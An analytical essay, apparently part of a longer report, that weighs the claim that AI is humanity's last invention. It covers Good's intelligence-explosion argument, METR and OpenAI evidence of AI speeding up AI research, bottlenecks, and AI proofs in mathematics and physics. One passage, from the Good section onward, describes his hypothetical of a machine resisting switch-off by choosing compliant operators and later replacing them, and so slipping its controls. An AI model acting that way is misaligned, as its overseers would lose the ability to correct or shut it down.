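The checking is now a little less independent. A forum post by boboviz (2025), quoting the news site STAT, says that Google DeepMind made a one-time gift to keep the contest going for about a year. The gift came after the 2020 and 2024 rounds, so it can't have affected those scores.

Predicted protein shapes are now widely used. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million of them, and *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an atlas from another program that adds many more. But laboratories still have to measure shapes, partly to find out where the predictions are wrong.

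The broader claims have done much worse. The title of Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) is accurate. The accuracy of predictions for protein complexes rose enormously in 2022, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. Complexes of antibodies and the molecules they bind, which matter for designing drugs, were especially difficult.

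Some people also claimed that the same methods had solved the structures of RNA and DNA. CASP (2026) reports that in two contests the new methods were usually no better than older ones, and that both kinds of method failed badly when no similar structure was already known. The most likely reason is that laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the programs had much less data to learn from.

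## The argument that artificial intelligence is the last invention

The claim that AI is the last invention comes from I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Biologists could judge AlphaFold by comparing its predicted protein shapes with measured ones, but no comparison that simple will settle Good's claim, because it covers every kind of invention at once.

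### Good's argument step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So the machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
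5. So the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good had sketched the idea in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Others had come close before him. The timeline in lukeprog's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes John von Neumann suggesting in 1949 that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it could build more complex ones.

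Hardly anyone disputes the second step, but the third has a gap. Good compared the machine with any single person, whereas thousands of people in many companies design and build a modern computer. A machine could surpass each of them and still be unable to do what they do together, although its owners could run many copies of it.

The fourth step depends on whether the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them, which Good's premises leave open. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each redesign takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, any number of them, up to some physical limit, can be completed within five years. If each takes 25 per cent longer than the one before, the tenth takes about seven and a half years and no explosion happens.

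Good's conclusion is also weaker than the slogan drawn from it. He wrote that people would *need* to invent nothing more, so they might still invent for pleasure or because they distrust the machine. He also expected invention to continue, with machines doing more of it than people ever had.

His proviso about control is hard to meet. In 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reprints, he explained why people couldn't rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend operators who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. If nobody knows how to control the machine, people still need at least one more invention, and they may not get the chance to make it.

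### What became of earlier forecasts

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also thought designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he built much of his paper around a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. Engineers drew little on such a theory to make today's language models, which they trained on enormous amounts of text.

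Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not in 1985 and still cannot, most obviously in plumbing and nursing. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had made the narrower forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years later than they forecast.

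In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline passed in 1997 with the problem clearly unsolved. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky said it had misquoted him.

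Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because programs would obviously do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. Both periods have passed. Programs now help to read many kinds of scan, but American hospitals employ more radiologists than in 2016 and struggle to fill vacancies. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Besides analyzing images, radiologists decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

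Adding these four failed forecasts to the eight dated claims counted earlier would lower the rule-of-succession estimate from 10 per cent to 7 per cent (1/14). But people quote these forecasts because they failed, and the first three forecasters had almost no measurements of progress to extrapolate from.

Forecasters who have measurements have recently erred in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete by December. At the time, the best measured model could complete tasks of about five hours half the time, and Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model was estimated at about 12 hours, though with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

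*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) erred the other way. It described month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of the team calculated that the quantities they had forecast were progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to 75 per cent.

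### How the claim differs from earlier ones

Earlier inventions have made inventing easier. Printing let inventors build on what people in other countries had already tried. In 1876 Thomas Edison opened a laboratory in New Jersey whose staff invented for a living, and large companies later copied the arrangement. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so a version of Good's loop was running long before modern AI. The loop didn't cause runaway progress because people still had to do part of the work in every round, and keeping up Moore's law took more and more human work.

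The part of research that people still do limits how fast the whole can go. If machines did nine-tenths of research instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. If machines did 99 per cent, it would go a hundred times as fast. The limit disappears only when people have nothing left to do. Every earlier aid to invention left some of the work to people, so we can learn little from its success about a machine that would do all of it.

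Unlike earlier universal machines, Good's machine could also supply whatever other inventions it needed. But this ability follows from his definition, which doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. Someone announcing a last invention today has to show that an actual system fits the definition.

### AI doing AI research in late 2026

The most direct evidence concerns AI research itself, the part of invention that Good's argument depends on first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models have reached horizons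 of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

At this rate, models would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, after a little over six more doublings, in about September 2028. At METR's earlier estimate of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in mid-2030. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 figures, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because a training method that had produced rapid gains would take up a larger share of spending on computing, but growth had not slowed by November.

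Two checks of METR's method suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a plausible systematic error would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would move the projected date for reaching a horizon of one working year by only about four months.

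Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but difficulty rises more steadily with length among the longer tasks that matter now.

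METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. In the same November study, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a small part of AI research, but the loop depends on it, because a machine needs a way to measure whether its successor is better before it can reliably improve it.

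OpenAI has measured how its agents do on work its researchers give them. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company estimates agents do three days' work for each day a human researcher does.

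The follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

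Agents fail slightly more than half the time on three-hour jobs inside OpenAI, while the best models succeed half the time on METR's 27-hour tasks. Using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real jobs have unclear goals and depend on things nobody wrote down. Some may also be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI can be left alone with a 27-hour job. It doesn't show that progress has stalled, since success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

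### The estimate from inside Anthropic

The finding that most changed forecasters' minds came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. A combined score on many tests had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

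With AI's help, progress was 1.9 times its old rate. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase, or 0.72 of the old rate. On that estimate, progress without AI would have been 1.18 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) accordingly put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times. The same calculation with the wider range gives anything from 1.08 to 2.5 times.

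Readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The score also leans towards tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis of several measures, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics and warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

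Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human research team in the world. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Such an AI would be close to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

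The group had moved its forecasts before, though by less. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts only slightly. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that METR's figures implied in November. The forecasters admit that they don't know why their model was wrong.

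The November update extrapolates several trends to dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate. Most of these methods rely on recent data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be. If the acceleration turns out to be 1.1 times instead of 1.7, several of the dates will move together.

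Even so, the 1.9-fold figure is relevant to the step that Good's premises left open. It is evidence that AI systems have begun to shorten the time needed to improve AI systems. It can't show whether the next improvements will come faster still, or whether the process could continue without the people still involved.

### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is the best-known critic of the view that such a loop would quickly make people unnecessary. He and Sayash Kapoor call their position "AI as normal technology", a name that misleads many people. Narayanan (2026) explains in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the two expect AI to transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution but reject the idea that people will have nothing left to do.

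Narayanan separates inventing a technology from turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the later stages, as American factory owners found when they bolted electric motors to their old shafts and belts. Downes (2026) summarises Narayanan's lecture as saying that the bottlenecks are in decisions, testing, evaluation and other work that has to happen outside the AI laboratory, rather than in cognition. Narayanan concludes that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

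Narayanan says his framework applies "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and his example is recursive self-improvement, the process in Good's fourth step. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it, because he thinks that even self-improving AI would meet the same obstacles outside the laboratory. He gave the lecture in July 2026, four months before METR published its estimate.

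Writing in the Taipei Times, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey directly challenges Good's phrase. He compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although its engines were among the best in the world. AI might find a promising drug in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test it, manufacture it and get it approved.

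Frey adds that to make people unnecessary, AI would have to outperform people who are using AI, which is harder than outperforming people alone. He cites the board game Go, where researchers showed in 2023, years after a program had beaten one of the world's best players, that an amateur could reliably defeat top programs by steering them into unusual positions. This is good evidence that AI can have hidden weaknesses, but weaker evidence of what people contribute, because the researchers found the winning strategy by training another program to look for it, and the amateur learned it from that program's games.

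Frey's third point is that much practical knowledge isn't written down. Engineers from several countries travelled to Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn his methods from blueprints. AI trained on documents will lack such knowledge. But Ford's visitors learned a great deal by watching, and machines with cameras might too. He replies that workers may refuse to share what they know and that European privacy law would forbid recording everything.

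Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, draws the opposite lesson from METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. The finding applies to AI research, where an experiment usually means running a program rather than waiting for a slow physical process, such as a tumour shrinking or a bridge rusting. OpenAI was more cautious in its September report. It warned of many potential bottlenecks even in AI research and said that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

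Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "invention". Frey counts a breakthrough as an invention only once it improves people's lives, so slow trials and regulators count against Good's claim. They don't count against it if an invention is just a working design, because nobody has to invent anything while waiting five years to see whether patients survive. The bottlenecks are therefore strong evidence against a sudden transformation of the economy but weaker evidence against Good's claim. The failures in METR's evaluations count against the claim more directly, or at least against the view that Good's machine already exists, because people had to supply the ideas.

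### Promises to cure all disease

In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set a goal of helping to cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. AI has since led others to suggest much earlier dates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years' progress in biology into five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, said in a 2025 television interview that AI might help to end disease within about a decade.

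The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reports on scientists' doubts about such promises. Some interviewees like the technology, including the cardiologist Eric Topol, who studies its uses in healthcare and considers himself a Hassabis superfan.

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, four for discovery and laboratory work and eight for human trials and approval. If AI made the discovery and laboratory work instant, the drug would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast. This is the usual argument against quick cures, and it is sound for any single drug.

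Frey's argument is less convincing for medicine as a whole. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates well enough that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Trials can also go faster when governments and companies are determined enough. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing, manufacturing and approval took nearly all of those eleven months, which supports Frey's point about where the delay lies, but new vaccines had usually taken many years.

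Amodei's essay is more careful than a promise to cure everything. He discusses limits such as slow experiments, missing data and the rules that govern trials. His timeline begins only when powerful AI exists, so his predictions can't be proved wrong until several years after someone builds such a system. The promise to end all disease is weaker, because new infections and drug resistance threaten it as they did Macfarlane Burnet's forecast in 1962. Tumours also evolve resistance to drugs, and nobody has a complete list of diseases or an agreed view on whether ageing is one.

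### Which warning signs apply

The eight warning signs fit the last-invention claim unevenly.

| Warning sign | Does it apply to the claim about AI? |
|---|---|
| The claim slides from one domain to everything | Yes. The clearest acceleration is in programming and mathematics, and the claim covers all invention |
| Nobody can say what would show that it is true | Partly. The AI Futures Project has defined its milestones, but the main one depends on what a company would prefer to do, and there is no agreed test for invention in general |
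| The speaker treats a known anomaly as a detail | Partly. METR reported its models' failures openly, but forecasts based on scores from checkable tasks mostly leave such failures out |
| New instruments are opening unexplored ranges | No. They would leave more to discover, but Good's machine could do the discovering |
| The problem can adapt to the remedy | Yes, for Good's proviso. A machine might find ways round its controls, as he warned in 1970 |
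| The speaker assumes that whatever is possible will be cheap | Partly. AI can already be expensive to use for research |
| The forecast has no deadline | No. The leading forecasts name 2027 or 2028 |
| The speaker gains if people believe the claim | Yes for AI companies, less clearly for METR and the AI Futures Project |

The cost of using AI for research is easy to overlook because a single question to a chatbot costs so little. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. That is far more than most scientists earn, so a laboratory with an ordinary budget might keep its human inventors even if the machines were better. But prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, so cost is more likely to delay machines taking over invention than to prevent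 it.

The speakers also have different interests. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, and investors will pay more for a company they believe is about to automate research. But Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown, and the AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause because it thinks companies don't know how to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Campaigners for a pause also benefit from alarming forecasts, though in a different way.

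Two of the four favourable signs are missing. Nobody can go through every possible invention, and there is no proof like Turing's that one machine is enough. Independent checking has begun, but METR could publish only part of what it saw. Replacement is the strongest sign, since agents already do much of the programming and routine research inside the leading AI companies. But Edison's claim about theatres had that sign too, and replacing most of an inventor's work isn't enough for Good's claim to hold.

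## Whether AI is finishing mathematics and theoretical physics

Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians began to ask in public whether their subject was ending. "Ending" could mean that mathematics will run out of questions, that people will stop doing the research, or that proving a theorem first will no longer be worth much, and any one of these could happen without the others.

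### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a formula whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip of the plane, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the strip's centre line.

For more than a century, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function only in a sliver at each edge of the critical strip that narrows with height. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by one of its models, that the outer eighth of the strip on each side contains no zeros. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that the number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the limit is roughly √*x*. For *x* = 10¹⁶, those limits are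 about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of repeated work under his guidance and draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean version, which is 17 million lines long. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

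Nobody had read those lines when Lean's users certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
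3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found that they matched.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

A reader therefore has to trust a short statement and the checking programs, but not the 17 million lines. When Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification of the finite simple groups, a large case was still unproved, and Lean would not have certified a proof with that gap. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean version of the whole classification. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers while producing it, all minor and correctable.

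The first check still needs people who know the subject. In October OpenAI announced a proof that a rigorous version of quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this kind of theory to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but nobody had shown that the mathematics was sound. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found that the formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

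### Local smoothing and the October releases

In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that a wave can focus very sharply only for a brief time, so that at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than when it is most focused. This is called the local smoothing conjecture. Three mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction.

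According to the Chinese news site DoNews, the model constructed a new auxiliary equation that was the key to the proof. If so, it did more than apply a known method. OpenAI still calls its manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

The 6 October release was much broader. Leech and colleagues count 372 problems on which the model reported results, out of about 4,000 OpenAI gave it. It fully solved 63 per cent of these and solved special cases of another 27 per cent, so it fully solved about 6 per cent of the 4,000. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a service anyone can subscribe to.

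*OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave several public models 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 14 per cent. Other AI models judged the answers without reference solutions, so that figure is less certain than a count of Lean proofs.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

GPT-6 Astra did far better on physics problems that someone had already solved. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists contributed 50 problems related to current research. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to give a new answer.

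One such problem is to find a particular time in the life of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper covers the five-dimensional case. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that solves them without breaking down at the end points. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this.

The AI systems worked alone, without hints, and Chandra and colleagues graded only the final numbers. Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly when it could search the web, and 46 when it couldn't. The 50 attempts with web access cost $116, or $2.33 each. Each system had only one run, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

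At first Astra's score seemed to be nearly 90 per cent. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), the organisers showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's replies attributed the mistakes to the experts, which was correct for most of the disputed problems. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now uses Astra to check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always finds something to comment on.

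Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other system solved it either.

Astra scored 98 per cent on problems from Chandra and colleagues, who call them "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. Its 14 per cent on open problems measures something different, because nobody knows whether existing techniques are enough to solve them.

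### Why mathematics has no final list of answers

Hardly anyone says outright that mathematics will run out of questions, but one start-up's slogan, "Solve math, solve everything", comes close. Howlett quotes it in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* as an example of the industry's ambitions.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 rules out one kind of completion, because no consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer program could list can settle every statement about whole numbers. (Gödel's own version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

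If the axioms are true as well as consistent, there is a short argument from Turing's result that no machine can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a particular symbol:

1. Suppose that the axioms settle every statement about whole numbers.
2. "This program will never print the symbol" can be translated into a statement about whole numbers, by using a number to record each stage of the program's run.
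3. A machine could list all possible proofs from the axioms, one after another. By step 1, it would eventually reach a proof or a disproof of the translated statement.
4. That machine would answer Turing's question for every program, which is impossible. So the axioms leave some statement unsettled.

Some of the unsettled statements look like school algebra. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that, for any such axioms, there is an equation built from whole numbers, additions and multiplications that has no whole-number solution, although the axioms can't prove this. Adding this fact as an axiom settles that equation but leaves others unsettled. OpenAI's October release includes a proof of a related limit, that no algorithm can tell which of these equations have solutions in fractions.

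Gödel's theorem doesn't show that mathematicians will always have interesting questions. The statements that the usual axioms can't settle might all be dull, while every problem people care about can be settled by those axioms, as the Riemann hypothesis was. Particular lists of problems can also run out. The Decoder reports that, of about 1,000 Paul Erdős problems collected on a website, about 380 were listed as solved by September 2025, and roughly 50 more were solved in early 2026.

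A better reason to expect more questions is that answering one raises others. The exponential time hypothesis was, roughly, the conjecture that a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer to solve as the number of unknowns grows. Hundreds of papers relied on it to show that tasks in databases, geometry and biology couldn't be done much faster. In October OpenAI's models disproved it with a proof in Lean, so computer scientists have to ask again how fast each of those tasks can be done.

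The Riemann proof had a similar effect. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to families of other number systems, though its result is so far conditional on three published theorems. Lagrange and Diderot judged how much mathematics was left by the problems they knew, and anyone who judges it by counting the famous problems solved in 2026 makes the same mistake.

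### Why endless questions don't protect jobs

Until the mid-twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for astronomers, insurers or armies. The amount of calculation has since grown enormously, but the job has disappeared. Mathematical research could also stop needing people, even if many questions remain unanswered.

Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent AI from doing the mathematics that people do, because it limits people who reason from a fixed list of axioms just as much as machines. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds must be more than machines, because people can see the truth of statements that a given machine can't prove. But to see that such a statement is true, a person has to know that the machine's axioms are consistent, and people are often unsure of that or wrong about it. Adopting new axioms doesn't give people an advantage either,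 because machines can do the same.

The fear became acute on 8 September, when OpenAI announced that its model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Two days later the mathematician Ken Ono warned students at Berkeley that their future profession "might not even exist", or might be very different than they expected. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the audience's anger. It also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

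Aaronson, like I. J. Good, is talking about what people need to do, and they may go on proving theorems for pleasure. He also gives a practical reason for them to keep up, arguing in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. He concedes that this matters less to anyone happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

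### Proving theorems and understanding them

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argues that theorems were never the real product of mathematics. He distinguishes "official math", the formal deduction of theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuition that lets people find and use them. For example, he thinks his own best work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal, but his reputation came from a theorem he later proved using one of them, which solved a classical problem.

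On this view, mathematicians reward theorems because a hard theorem used to be good evidence that its author understood something new. It no longer is, because AI produces theorems that nobody understands. Bessis's example shows that definitions can matter more than proofs, but it doesn't show that AI will be bad at definitions.

Terence Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, reaches a similar conclusion in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He describes five stages for a proof: someone finds it, checks it, explains it clearly, gets other mathematicians to absorb it, and works it into the standard theory. He expects AI to make proofs abundant rather than scarce, so that they pile up at the later stages. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for work at those later stages.

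Tao would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Lean users certified it. Days later, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians started working to understand the proof at once, but with a great deal of help from AI. McBurnett describes how a team at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 300,000 lines, and how Michael Rubinstein directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation. About ninety people and their AI agents also examined a rival 940-page proof, written without AI. They found 293 false statements and showed that the proof relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

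Mathematicians who move from proving theorems to explaining them may not stay employed for long. Tao replies that acceptance by a community of mathematicians is inherently a human process. That is true, but universities and governments will decide how many people to pay to take part.

Others are more hopeful. In late October Ben Green opened a Royal Society meeting on AI by saying there was potential for "a golden age of mathematics", though he added that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. He could be right about both, because mathematics could flourish even if mathematicians' careers do not. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that more than 750 people watched the meeting online.

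### What calculation leaves to physicists

Physicists have an extra reason to doubt that AI is finishing their subject. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has to build a theory, choose a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation before Astra has anything to solve. In their experience, AI agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

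Theories also have to match the world. Scientific American explains that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations sometimes make a fluid's speed infinite, which can't happen in nature. Physicists still have to work out what real fluids do where the equations fail. Similarly, a machine that calculated perfectly could give Stephen Hawking's successors many candidates for a final theory, but physicists would need observations to choose between them.

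### Testing the three claims

| Claim | What would show that it is true | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics is running out of questions | Nothing could for the whole subject, though small parts such as elementary geometry can be closed | Major results keep raising new questions |
| People will stop doing the research | AI alone does as well as AI with expert guidance, including at choosing problems | Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, but the Riemann proof took months of guidance |
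| Proving a theorem first is losing its value | Universities, journals and prize committees stop rewarding it | Leading mathematicians recommend the change, but people still fight over credit |

The Navier–Stokes proof led to one of those disputes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies the allegation.

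Two facts favour the claim that people will stop doing research: independent people have checked the main results, and AI is already replacing people in proving theorems and doing calculations. But the claim generalises from those tasks to all of research, which is a familiar warning sign. Some of the speakers also have a stake in the claim, since Ono works for Axiom and Alpöge works for Anthropic.

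The months of guidance behind the Riemann proof are the best evidence that experts still matter, but Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The experts' role may shrink, as it did in chess. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs kept improving and the human partner now adds little.
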